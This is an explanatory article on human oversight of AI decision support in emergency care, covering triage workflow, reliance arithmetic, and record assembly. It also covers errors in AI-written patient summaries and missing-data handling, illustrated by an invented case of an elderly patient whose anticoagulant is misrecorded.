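# Human oversight of clinical AI decision support under time pressure and incomplete patient records

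## Urgent decisions, incomplete records and the clinician's check on AI advice

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information, risk scores or recommendations. Older forms are simple, such as a pop-up that warns when two drugs interact. Newer ones use artificial intelligence (AI) to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate, summarize years of notes in a paragraph, or propose a diagnosis. Usually a clinician reads the output and decides what to do with it, and hospitals rely on the clinician to catch the software's mistakes.

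AI advice is hard to check in emergency departments, ambulances and acute wards. Many decisions there are time-critical, meaning a delay of minutes or a few hours can itself cause harm. Clinicians often make them from a record that is partial, out of date or at odds with what the family reports. They have little time to check the software's advice and may have no better information than the software used.

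### From arrival to admission or discharge

*Streamlining emergency nursing care post-pandemic* divides an emergency visit into five phases: registration, initial assessment, consultation, intervention, and a decision to admit, discharge or transfer the patient. At registration, staff may have little more than a name, a date of birth and whatever the ambulance crew passed on. *The scope of emergency nursing* notes that patients in most countries can walk in without a referral, whereas in Denmark a family doctor, an out-of-hours physician or the ambulance service must refer them first. If the hospital has treated the patient before, staff can open the electronic health record it keeps on them, but that record may lack information that other care organisations hold.

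Triage, the sorting of patients by urgency, comes next. NHS England's *Guidance for emergency departments* groups it under initial assessment, together with streaming (directing patients to the right service) and rapid assessment and treatment. *Factors Associated With Prolonged Emergency Department (ED) Length of Stay (LOS)* describes triage at a teaching hospital in Nepal, where a nurse or intern records the main complaint and its duration, pulse, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and mental state. The Australasian Triage Scale then sets the longest acceptable wait for a doctor, which is zero in category 1, 10 minutes in category 2 and 120 minutes in category 5. In England, initial assessment should take place within 15 minutes of arrival. The health minister Karin Smyth calls this guidance rather than a target (Smyth (2026), in *Accident and Emergency Departments*),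 though another government answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Accident and Emergency Departments*, calls it a national target.

A doctor then examines the patient, orders tests and often starts treatment before the results are back. Clinicians begin with pattern recognition and memorised checklists, and only later work through diagnostic hypotheses one by one, according to Born, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) in *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*. *Identifying the Main Bottlenecks in the Workflow of Saudi Arabian Emergency Departments* rates a department "world class" if the decision to admit, discharge or transfer comes less than 30 minutes after the patient's first contact with a doctor, and acceptable if it takes 30 to 60 minutes. For the whole visit, NHS England's *The model emergency department* repeats the pledge that at least 95% of patients should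 leave the department within four hours.

By the end of the visit, the team has blood results, perhaps a scan, and some idea of how the patient responded to treatment. These describe her present state, but her medical history can remain as unclear as it was when she arrived. *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine* (Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf, 2026) lists few earlier records, a language barrier, intoxication and an altered mental state as reasons for this.

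### A patient with a missing history

In an invented case, an ambulance crew picks up a 79-year-old woman from the floor of her home at night. She has kidney disease and atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke by letting clots form in the heart. She is confused and cannot explain what happened. The hospital has one old letter about her, which lists warfarin, an anticoagulant (a drug that slows clotting). Nobody can access her family doctor's record at this hour. Her daughter says "they stopped her warfarin".

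The daughter's sentence is a family report, or what clinicians call collateral history, meaning what a relative or carer says about a patient's symptoms, medicines or usual state. It is useful but ambiguous. The patient's doctors may have stopped warfarin without replacing it, perhaps because she bled. They may equally have switched her to a newer anticoagulant, in which case the daughter is right but the patient still bleeds more easily than other people. Kidney disease increases this risk because the kidneys clear several of the newer drugs, which build up when the kidneys work poorly.

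The team needs the answer within the hour. If she hit her head and is bleeding inside the skull, they will want to reverse any anticoagulant quickly. If a stroke made her fall, an anticoagulant in her blood may rule out the drug that dissolves clots. The team could find out systematically through medication reconciliation, which means comparing several sources to establish which medicines a patient actually takes. On a weekday morning someone could call the family doctor or the pharmacy, but at night the team has only a letter and a sentence to go on.

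### The pace of decisions

*Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues, 2026) reports how often five physicians in a German surgical intensive-care unit made clinical decisions. A medical student shadowed them through 38 twelve-hour day shifts and tallied each decision as it happened, counting 17,953 in total, or about 39 an hour.

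Small decisions inflate that figure. The team rated 89.7% of the decisions as small, such as stopping a stable medication, using a severity score it had devised for the study and had not validated. Another 10.2% were medium, such as removing a breathing tube after a successful trial without the ventilator. Only eight were large, and seven more concerned the end of life. Without the small decisions, about four an hour remain. Five volunteers in one unit are also a small sample, and results from an intensive-care unit may not apply to an emergency department.

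Even so, a clinician making four major decisions an hour among thirty-five minor ones has little time to read the notes behind an AI summary. A decision that seems minor when it is made can also become important later. Whoever stopped the 79-year-old's tablet presumably considered it routine, but it is the fact about her that the night team most needs to know.

### What the software offers

A risk model uses recorded data to estimate the probability of an event such as sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Triage tools often work this way, combining age, complaint, vital signs, other illnesses and medicines to estimate how likely the patient is to need admission or intensive care. In urgent use, the model's handling of missing inputs and its calibration both matter a good deal. A missing input is information that the model requires or normally uses but that is unavailable for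 this patient. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group an 80% probability of an event, about 80% of them will have it.

Other systems, called large language models, are AI models trained on text that can summarise notes, answer questions and propose diagnoses. In an emergency department, one might be used to condense a patient's old letters, draft a handover or suggest other explanations for the confusion. Ashiq and colleagues warn that these models can invent facts, leave out important negative findings and handle uncertainty badly, and they oppose any autonomous use in emergency care. A summary of the 79-year-old's case could be wrong just because the model copied "warfarin" from the letter. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to reduce diagnostic errors in emergency medicine* (2024) adds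 a use away from the bedside, in which software gives clinicians feedback on how their earlier cases turned out.

Some software interrupts clinicians with an alert, and some waits until they look something up. Born and colleagues reviewed 83 studies of information systems in emergency departments, not all of them AI, and found that alerts showed a benefit far more often once the physician had a working diagnosis. Before that point, 6 of 18 alerting systems showed a benefit, compared with 8 of 9 systems that physicians consulted by choice. After it, 27 of 28 alerts about imaging or medication orders showed a benefit. The reviewers explain that physicians are overloaded with information early on and do not respond to alerts. A separate problem is alert fatigue, in which clinicians respond less to alerts because many of them are false or unhelpful.

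### What "oversight" can mean

"Human oversight" can refer to at least three arrangements, which AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes. With a human in the loop, a person approves each decision before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person watches the system and steps in when something looks wrong. With a human in command, people decide over time whether and how to use the system, and whether it serves its purpose.

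The middle term has different meanings in different papers. In *Ethical–Regulatory Guidelines for AI in Palliative Care Rehabilitation*, the human steps in when the system crosses a preset threshold or an anomaly appears. In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026), the AI starts an action without prior review and staff look at it afterwards. The difference hardly matters for a routine outreach call, but for a time-critical decision, a review after the action may come too late to help. Both versions depend on escalation, which means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority under a stated rule, and on abstention, where the system gives no answer and hands the case to a person. Poursoltan and colleagues also describe a mode with no influence on care, the silent trial, in which a hospital runs the system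 on live patients but hides its output from clinicians to measure how it would have performed.

The clinician at the bedside may not be the overseer of an AI tool. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which designated people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. In their example of software that looks for bleeding on head CT scans, the emergency clinician or radiologist who reads its flags is a user. The overseers are a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who watch for changes in the model's performance. Elsewhere in the framework, however, a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is a real-time overseer. A hospital that relies on clinicians to check AI advice has to know whether it means them to act as users or overseers, because oversight in this sense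 needs assigned people, training and allotted time.

Having a person in the loop guarantees little by itself. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), points out that if an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a nominal check fails when clinicians cannot reliably detect errors, have no time to question the output, or receive too many recommendations. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on an automated system by following wrong advice or by failing to act when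 no advice appears.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of success: the human takes over when the system fails, the human catches the system's errors, or the two together outperform either alone ("synergy").

### The arithmetic of a check

Take a decision with two options, such as whether or not to treat the 79-year-old as having an anticoagulant in her blood. The AI recommends one option and the clinician accepts or rejects it, which gives four outcomes:

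| | Clinician accepts | Clinician rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Correct decision | Error (under-reliance) |
| AI is wrong | Error (over-reliance) | Correct decision |

The labels follow *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), which reserves "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. Now let *a* be the probability that the AI is wrong, *c* the probability that the clinician accepts wrong advice, and *r* the probability that the clinician rejects right advice. Then

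final error rate = *a*·*c* + (1 − *a*)·*r*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a clinician working alone errs in 15% of cases and the AI errs in 10%. Over 1,000 decisions, the AI would be wrong 100 times and right 900 times.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice rejected | Final errors per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.5, *r* = 0.05 | 50 | 45 | 95 (9.5%) |
| *c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.05 | 80 | 45 | 125 (12.5%) |
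| *c* = 0.8, *r* = 0.12 | 80 | 108 | 188 (18.8%) |

With an error rate of 9.5%, the pair does better than the clinician alone and half a percentage point better than the AI alone, which is synergy. At 12.5%, the clinician does better with the AI than without it, but the clinician's check makes the pair less accurate than the AI alone. At 18.8%, the pair does worse than the clinician alone, so the hospital would have fewer errors without the software.

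The clinician's check improves on the AI's accuracy only if *r* is smaller than *a*(1 − *c*)/(1 − *a*). That limit is about 5.6% when *c* is 0.5 and about 2.2% when *c* is 0.8. When the AI is usually right, a clinician who misses most of its errors improves on it only by making very few mistaken rejections. The formula leaves out a good deal, so this result does not yet justify removing the clinician.

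The simple formula ignores what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller formula that splits cases by the human's first judgement. It assumes that human and AI err independently and that nobody changes their mind when the AI agrees with them. Under this formula, the clinician in the first row of the table would make 150 errors alone. The advice corrects 90 of them and turns 35 right answers into wrong ones, which leaves 95 errors. In the last row, it corrects only 27 errors and turns 65 right answers into wrong ones. The simple formula counts these new errors together with those the clinician would have made anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the first judgement and the advice agree.

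It is doubtful that the clinician's judgement is independent of the AI's. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, from skin lesions to hotel reviews, people who had not seen the AI's answer tended to err on the same cases as the AI. When the AI was wrong and a first person disagreed with it, a second person judging alone also disagreed with it only 47% of the time. The overlap in errors could well be larger for the 79-year-old, because the clinician and the software would both rely on the same old letter and remark by her daughter.

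The formula also gives every error the same weight, although a missed bleed in the skull and an unnecessary scan do very different amounts of harm, and it ignores the time that checking takes. When there are more than two options, a clinician can reject wrong advice and still choose wrongly. The formula also leaves out cases where the software raised no alert and nobody then examined the patient.

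Finally, *a*, *c* and *r* are averages over many patients and shifts. A hospital might measure *a* = 0.10 across a year of patients, most of them with good records, and still know very little about how often the AI is wrong for patients whose medicines nobody can confirm.

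## How AI assembles a patient's history from partial sources, and where errors enter

Software has to assemble the 79-year-old's history from what other people have typed, coded or dictated about her before it can summarise that history or estimate her risk. The hospital matches her to a record and requests what other organisations hold. Software then selects notes, merges lists of medicines and diagnoses, adds what the family said and writes a summary. A score or recommendation comes last. An error at one step carries into the next, and by the end it usually looks the same as correct information.

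Nobody on the night team knows that her family doctor stopped her warfarin in March and started apixaban, a newer anticoagulant that needs no routine clotting tests. She took her last tablet at six in the evening, so she does have an anticoagulant in her blood. Each step in assembling her history can preserve or lose that fact.

### Finding the patient's record

To find a patient's record, the hospital's computer compares the patient's name, date of birth, sex, address and, where the country has one, national patient number with those it already holds. Some systems require exact agreement on a few fields. Others add log(*m*/*u*) to a score for each field that agrees, where *m* is the probability that the field agrees when two records belong to the same person and *u* is the probability that it agrees when they belong to different people. Agreement on sex roughly doubles the odds of a match,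 because half of all strangers share it, while agreement on a full date of birth multiplies the odds by many thousands. The system links pairs that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest for a person to decide.

A false match gives the patient somebody else's allergies and medicines, while a missed match leaves her own history in a second record that nobody opens. Lowering the matching threshold produces more false matches, and raising it produces more missed ones. Neither setting works well for a confused patient whose name the ambulance crew spelled by ear. Staff sometimes notice a false match because the record contains something implausible, such as a prostate operation in a woman's history. A missed match is harder to notice because an empty record looks the same as that of a patient who has never been ill.

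Most of the information the team needs is held in other systems. *AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Daly, Delen and colleagues, 2026) describes health data as fragmented across institutions and subject to complex access rules. The old letter is in the hospital's system, while the apixaban is recorded in the family doctor's and the pharmacy's. A request to an outside system can come back empty because the patient has no record there, because she declined to share it, because the connection timed out or because the other system failed to match her identity. If the screen shows "no medicines found" in all four cases, the clinician cannot tell which one occurred.

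Users also narrow the search. ChatEHR lets staff at Stanford Medicine question a large language model about a patient's record. Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) explain in *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* that users choose which data sources and what time range to load before they ask anything. A clinician who loads twelve months of hospital notes excludes the rest of the record, and may forget this by the time the answer appears.

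### Choosing which notes to read

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called its context window, is measured in tokens, units about the size of a short word. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians tried a summary tool built into Epic, a widely used American record system. The tool, which used a 2023 model and was tested in 2024, had 8,192 tokens for the notes and the summary together. Physicians complained about the limit 27 times, and one reported that only two notes fitted. The page for Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* lists a capacity of up to twenty million tokens, enough for a whole longitudinal record. If a record exceeds the chosen model's window, the platform splits it into chunks and processes them in parallel, which could separate the note recording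 that one drug was stopped from the note recording that another was started.

More room also lets in more outdated text. *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery* (Lee, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) draws on about 100 hours of watching surgical teams at a teaching hospital use their records. One resident correctly wrote that a patient's feeding tube was out, but the copied part of the same note still listed it. A surgeon who never staples skin found "closed with staples", carried over from another template, in a note on their own operation and had no time to correct it. Clinicians blamed billing rules for much of the excess text and coped by copying the previous day's note. Even those who usually corrected errors might leave them uncorrected on a busy shift.

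Copied text is a particular problem for software that ranks notes by date. A copied sentence takes the date of the new note even though nobody has rechecked it, and ten copies can look like ten separate confirmations. If a clinic had pasted the 79-year-old's old medication list into a note last month, warfarin would look like a current medication.

### Reconciling medicines and diagnoses

No single source records what a patient swallows. Each one records a different event, as the table shows.

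| Source | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Old hospital letter | What staff believed she took on that date | Every later change |
| Family doctor's prescriptions | What the doctor authorised | Drugs from hospital clinics; whether she collected them |
| Pharmacy record | What left that pharmacy | Other pharmacies; whether she took the tablets |
| Boxes at home | What she has in the house | Which boxes she still uses |
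| Relative | What the relative saw or heard | Names, doses, recent changes |

Medication reconciliation works because different sources have different gaps, so one source can correct another. It works less well when staff have copied one list from another, because the two lists will agree even when both are wrong.

Published error rates for medication histories vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Some count a forgotten vitamin, while others count only serious mistakes with dangerous drugs. They usually check the history against a list that a pharmacist has compiled from an interview and at least one other source. That list is more accurate, but it may still differ from what the patient took. Omitted medicines are typically among the most common discrepancies. Histories may also include medicines the patient has stopped. Starting a drug produces a prescription and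 a pharmacy record, but the only sign that a patient has stopped one may be that no new prescription follows, so the old entry stays on the list until somebody deletes it.

Abbreviations add to the confusion. "D/c" can mean "discharge" or "discontinue", so "warfarin d/c" might mean that she went home on the drug or that she stopped taking it. "PE" can mean physical examination or pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and a reader or a model could easily assume the embolism in the notes of a woman on anticoagulants. Diagnoses can also lose detail when someone codes them. A doctor's "?stroke" can lose its question mark, and a code for kidney disease may omit its severity.

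Language models also make mistakes when they lack context. *Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, judged whether 92 older emergency patients should stop any of their 626 medicines. The model received structured data, such as laboratory values, but only the latest progress note and discharge summary. Ambiguous context, such as missing information, caused 39.3% of its errors. It advised stopping one patient's antidepressant because the drug can disturb the heart's rhythm, although the record contained no heart tracing and no history of such a disturbance. In another case, it advised stopping warfarin because it mistook the drug's intended effect, a raised INR (a blood test that shows how slowly blood clots), for a bleeding disorder.

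### What the family says

The daughter was right that "they stopped her warfarin", but a relative's reliability depends heavily on the question. Someone who lives with the patient is often the best witness to when the confusion began, but may not know the names of her tablets. The same relative could be very accurate about medicines if they fill her pill box every Sunday. A single accuracy figure for family reports would therefore mean little unless it specified the question and the relative's role in the patient's care.

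A note-taker can do as much harm as the person giving the history. If the note-taker writes "No anticoagulants" instead of "Daughter says warfarin stopped," the record contains an inference rather than what the daughter said, and it omits that she was the source.

Software that turns speech into notes can also record a possible treatment as one already given. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* examines AI summaries of calls in which doctors arranged transfers for patients with heart attacks. Several times, the referring doctor mentioned a drug that was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary listed it as given. Two of 31 summaries put events in the wrong order. For one patient with cirrhosis and an altered mental state, the model added a diagnosis that neither doctor had mentioned, a brain disturbance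 caused by liver disease. The doctors on these calls used standard terms, and speech from a frightened relative in a corridor is probably harder to summarize accurately.

When a patient needs an interpreter, the interpreter's wording also affects the history. "Blood thinner" in everyday English covers both aspirin and anticoagulants, and a translation may make the term even vaguer or wrongly specify one of them. A relative who interprets may shorten an answer, reply on the patient's behalf or leave out missed tablets to spare the patient embarrassment. A professional interpreter avoids much of this but takes time to reach at night. If the note does not name the interpreter, a later reader cannot tell the patient's words from a relative's.

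### How often summaries omit or invent facts

Researchers usually distinguish three kinds of error in AI summaries: omissions, which leave out something that matters; hallucinations, which state something the source does not contain; and inaccuracies, which contradict the source. For *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025), doctors checked summaries of 100 emergency visits against the original notes. A 2023 version of GPT-4 had written each summary from a single note of about 800 words. They found omissions in 47% of the summaries, hallucinations in 42% and inaccuracies in 10%. A third had no errors.

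The most common hallucinations occurred because the hospital had blanked out identifying details and the model filled in some of the blanks. In one summary it wrote that a patient's vertigo was likely due to a stroke, when the diagnosis was migraine. Ordinary notes contain no blanked-out words, so the hallucination rate in practice is probably lower than 42%. But ordinary notes do contain gaps, and the model filled in blanks despite instructions to add nothing that was not in the note. Most errors were minor, with an average potential for harm of 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 7. Two of the three errors rated most dangerous were omissions. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke team, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

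Newer systems seem to invent less but still leave things out. Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a 2025 pilot in which hospital physicians gave feedback on 100 AI drafts, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One draft correctly noted that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but did not mention that the treatment course was already complete and that the tablets were meant to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A reader would naturally have assumed the tablets were the rest of the treatment. The physician rated the omission as likely to cause moderate harm, whereas independent reviewers saw no risk.

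At the same institution, Shah and colleagues estimated 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies per ChatEHR summary, which looks much worse than the pilot's 2% and 20%. The tools and tasks differed, and so did the counting methods. Physicians in the pilot reported the errors they noticed, while an automated process split each ChatEHR summary into individual claims and compared them with the record. The automated process probably catches more errors but also makes some of its own.

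An omission is harder to find than a false statement, because the reader has no sentence to check and must search the record for what the summary lacks. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 5,000 hospital admissions to predict which sentences clinicians had carried over from the notes into their own summaries. The model then flagged likely omissions in 25 summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two clinicians reviewed the top ten candidates for each summary. In 24 of the 25, both clinicians confirmed at least one clinically meaningful omission.

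That result is less certain than it sounds. The reviewers saw no decoys, so nobody knows how readily they would have called a trivial sentence important, and each candidate came with an AI-written explanation that may have swayed them. At least one of the two clinicians confirmed 141 of the 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71. The method could also have missed omissions, because nobody read the full records.

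Kahl and colleagues found the same imbalance in the Epic tool. Across 147 summaries with written comments, physicians mentioned missing information 46 times and hallucinated or erroneous information five times. The missing fact was often in a note the tool had processed. The ten physicians chose when to comment, so these counts don't give an error rate. The team also cites a test on 450 notes with much lower figures, 1.47% for hallucinations and 3.45% for omissions, probably because it counted sentences or facts rather than whole summaries.

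| Source | Summaries | Omissions | Hallucinations | Inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits; reviewers checked each | 47% of summaries | 42% of summaries | 10% of summaries |
| Stanford | 100 discharge drafts; physicians' feedback | 25% of summaries | 2% of summaries | 20% of summaries |
| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR summaries; automated check | Not estimated | 0.73 per summary | 1.60 per summary |
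| Lin and colleagues | 25 admissions; two clinicians reviewed flagged sentences | Confirmed by both in 24 of 25 | Not assessed | Not assessed |

Some results are more favourable. In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025), clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries accurate, with weaknesses on rare diseases and on events spread over long periods. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* used simulated primary-care records, and raters preferred the AI version in 25 of 70 cases, partly because some clinicians' versions lacked detail. However, one AI summary said a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug because the patient's control was worsening, when the actual reason was that the patient tolerated the starting dose. An invented reason could badly mislead the night team. If the 79-year-old's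 anticoagulant was replaced with a newer one but the summary said it was stopped after a bleed, the team might conclude that she takes none.

All of these checks compare a summary only with the record, so a summary that repeats "warfarin" from an outdated letter counts as accurate even if the patient has stopped taking it. Summaries therefore probably mislead clinicians about the patient more often than these figures suggest.

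### What a missing value means

Once the history exists, software may use it to apply a rule or calculate a score, and must then handle any missing values. The system in *CDR-Agent* (Xiang, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) reads an emergency note, picks a suitable decision rule, extracts the rule's inputs and runs it as a short program. One of its rules recommends a neck scan for an injured patient who has any of five features, such as tenderness over the spine, intoxication or reduced alertness. In the automated tests, the program set any feature that the note did not mention to "false". This follows what programmers call the closed-world assumption, that anything not in the database is false. Run on a note that mentions none of the five features, the program would return "Imaging not necessary", just as it would if a doctor had checked for all five and found none. Xiang and colleagues chose this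 default to avoid false alarms in testing, and suggest that in practice clinicians could supply the missing values.

Statisticians handle missing data by asking why a value is missing. Let *Y* be the value and *X* everything else in the record, and let *R* = 1 if someone recorded *Y*.

- Under *missing completely at random*, P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1). A laboratory that drops one tube in a hundred produces gaps of this kind.
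- Under *missing at random*, P(*R* = 1 | *X*, *Y*) = P(*R* = 1 | *X*). Doctors may test older patients more often, but among patients with the same recorded features the test result itself has no bearing on who gets tested.
- Under *missing not at random*, *R* still depends on *Y* after accounting for *X*. A nurse asks for a test because the patient looks grey, and nobody writes down that she looked grey.

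The term "missing at random" misleads many readers because it allows systematic gaps, as long as the recorded data explain them. Nobody can confirm from the record alone that data are missing at random, since the check would require the missing values.

Many gaps in emergency department records are of the last kind, because doctors order tests when they suspect a problem. For example, they may test for lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in severe infection. In an invented group of 1,000 patients, doctors test 200, of whom 20 have sepsis. Four of the 800 untested patients also have it. The risk of sepsis is therefore 0.5% for patients with no lactate result, compared with 2.4% (24 in 1,000) for the whole group. The missing result predicts a lower risk because it reflects the doctors' judgement about whom to test, even though no one measured those patients' lactate.

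A model can fill that blank in several ways. Simple imputation uses a typical or normal value, which treats the untested patient as average or healthy. Regression imputation predicts the value from the patient's other data. Multiple imputation draws several plausible values so that the result reflects the uncertainty. Carrying the last value forward keeps the most recent measurement until a new one arrives. This is sensible for height but risky for blood pressure during a bleed, and the measurement's age needs to be given with it. Medication lists also carry entries forward, such as "warfarin" from the last letter. Daly and colleagues note that imputation can itself introduce bias.

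Other models leave missing values blank. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, learns at each branch where to send patients whose value is missing. With the invented numbers above, it would learn to treat a missing lactate as a sign of low risk. That works as long as doctors keep ordering the test in the same way. Suppose an interface fault then stops lactate results from reaching the model. The same patients would now all look untested, and a model that relied on this branch alone would give each of them a risk of 0.5% when the average is 2.4%. If the hospital instead starts testing everyone at triage, the model would overestimate risk, again without any change in the patients, because having a result no longer means that a doctor was worried.

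### Outcomes that nobody measured

The outcome can also be missing from the record, which affects what a model learns. In *Development and Validation of Machine Learning Models to Identify Emergency Department Patients*, Hinson, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to predict new or worsening kidney injury within 72 hours of leaving one of five emergency departments in the Johns Hopkins system. They defined injury by a rise in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. Of 1,124,017 visits, 65.5% had no repeat creatinine test in that period, mostly because the patients had gone home. Among the visits with a repeat test, 5.7% showed new or worsening injury, but this rate does not apply to all visits because doctors retest the patients they worry about.

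The team trained models in four ways. One dropped every visit without a repeat test. Another counted those visits as free of injury. A third used multiple imputation, with 20 simulated outcomes for each missing one. The fourth, inverse probability weighting, kept only the retested visits but gave more weight to those that resembled visits without a retest. In the basic form of this method, a patient who had a 25% chance of a repeat test and got one counts as four patients, to represent three similar patients who weren't retested as well.

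The choice made little difference to the usual measure, the area under the curve, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above one without it. It was between 0.80 and 0.82 for all four models. The predicted risks differed much more. For visits without a repeat test, Hinson and colleagues expected a true injury rate of about 2.05%. The model that had counted missing outcomes as "no injury" predicted 0.88% on average, while the weighted model predicted 2.13%. Even for retested visits, the "no injury" model predicted 3.36% against an observed 5.70%, because its training data included patients who were labeled uninjured without having been retested.

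Hinson and colleagues estimated the 2.05% by multiplying the observed 5.70% by 0.36, the ratio of chronic kidney disease rates in discharged and hospitalised patients from earlier work. Weighting and imputation also assume that outcomes are missing at random. The team argues that doctors decide whether to repeat a test based on a patient's history, kidney function and severity of illness, all of which are available to the model. This argument seems weaker for people at home, who may come back because they feel worse, or go to a hospital outside the system and leave no result. When the researchers varied the assumption, the area under the curve changed, but the methods' relative performance stayed much the same.

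The model also needs a baseline creatinine. It uses results from the previous 180 days or, if there are none, a formula for the patient's expected value. If the 79-year-old's earlier results are all with her family doctor, the formula could make her long-standing kidney disease look like a new injury.

### Whose records are thinnest

A patient's record can be thin because they have seen few doctors or because their doctors do not share a system. Recent migrants, people without a regular family doctor, homeless people and patients who move between hospitals are likely to arrive with little on file. When staff transliterate a patient's name in different ways, that patient's records are more likely to go unlinked. A patient who speaks another language may have a long record with little history in it, because each clinician wrote down only what they could understand.

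If software treats missing information as a negative finding, these patients will look healthier than they are. Comparing a model's performance across groups may not reveal this error. Hinson and colleagues found that their models performed similarly across sex, reported race and ethnicity, but they could test this only on visits with a repeat creatinine, so the comparison is weak evidence about groups that are less likely to return to the same hospital.

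### How true fragments became "not anticoagulated"

By two in the morning, the software has the hospital letter, the daughter's remark and a new blood result. It writes: "Atrial fibrillation, previously on warfarin, stopped per family. INR normal. Not anticoagulated." The patient is anticoagulated, though the rest of the summary is true.

The INR makes them convincing. Warfarin reduces the body's supply of several clotting factors, and the INR rises as a result. Apixaban blocks one factor directly, and at ordinary doses it barely changes the INR. A normal result is good evidence that she is not taking warfarin effectively and poor evidence about apixaban. To put invented numbers on it, suppose the team thinks it 60% likely that her doctors replaced warfarin with apixaban and 40% likely that she takes nothing. If the INR is normal in 80% of people on apixaban and 95% of people on no anticoagulant,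 the chance that she is on apixaban after a normal result is

0.6 × 0.8 / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 56%

The test changed the estimate by four percentage points. A laboratory can measure apixaban's effect with a test calibrated for the drug, but many hospitals cannot get a result quickly at night.

The team would have been safer with only the outdated letter, which would have led them to assume correctly that she was on an anticoagulant, though they would have had the wrong drug. The daughter's accurate remark removed warfarin from the history, but no other anticoagulant was added. The team may now leave the apixaban unreversed, or give a clot-dissolving drug on top of it.

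| Fragment | What it establishes | What would have exposed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Letter lists warfarin | She took it when someone wrote the letter | The letter's date, two years ago, beside the drug |
| Daughter says they stopped it | She no longer takes warfarin | Her exact words, and the question "What did they give her instead?" |
| Hospital record has no apixaban | Nobody entered it there | "Family doctor and pharmacy records not retrieved" |
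| INR is normal | Warfarin is not having its usual effect | "Does not rule out apixaban" |

Links to source documents help with only part of this. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart-failure patients that link key details to the original documents. Here, such links would have shown the age of the letter and the daughter's wording, but they could not have revealed the apixaban, because no document in the hospital mentions it. To find out about it, someone has to notice that atrial fibrillation still gives her a reason to take an anticoagulant, and ask whether she takes any other blood thinner and when she last took it. Even an answer like "some new tablet, twice a day" would be reason enough to treat her as anticoagulated until the pharmacy opened.

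## Three views of what makes AI advice safe in urgent care

The night team could still catch the software's mistake by asking the 79-year-old's daughter what the doctors gave her mother instead of warfarin. People who write about medical AI disagree about how much a hospital should rely on someone thinking to ask.

People take roughly three positions on what makes AI advice safe in urgent care. The clinical-judgement view is that advice is safe when a clinician who can examine its basis makes the decision. The system-safety view is that one person's check is not enough when there are only minutes to decide, so safety has to come from testing, design, staffing, monitoring and organisations that are accountable for what they install. The larger-role view is that clinicians also make mistakes without AI, and that leaving good advice unused harms patients too. Few people hold any of these views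 in a pure form. The medical associations that insist on the physician's authority also want hospitals to monitor the software, and one critic of the clinician's check would eventually let some AI work without it.

### A clinician who can examine the advice

The most demanding version comes from the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations. Its *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician, not just any user, to exercise review and final authority "over all AI outputs before they shape clinical care" and always to bear final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. American emergency medicine organisations take a similar position in the American College of Emergency Physicians' (ACEP) *Statement of Principles* (2026), under which emergency physicians "retain authority for patient care decisions".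 ACEP had brought these organisations together at a summit in October 2025, according to its *Leading EM Organizations Issue Consensus Statement on Artificial Intelligence in EM* (2026).

The American Academy of Nursing's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* also says AI should support "rather than supplant" nurses' judgement. The American Nurses Association's *The Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nursing Practice* (2022) goes further, quoting the profession's code of ethics, which makes nurses accountable "even in instances of system or technology failure".

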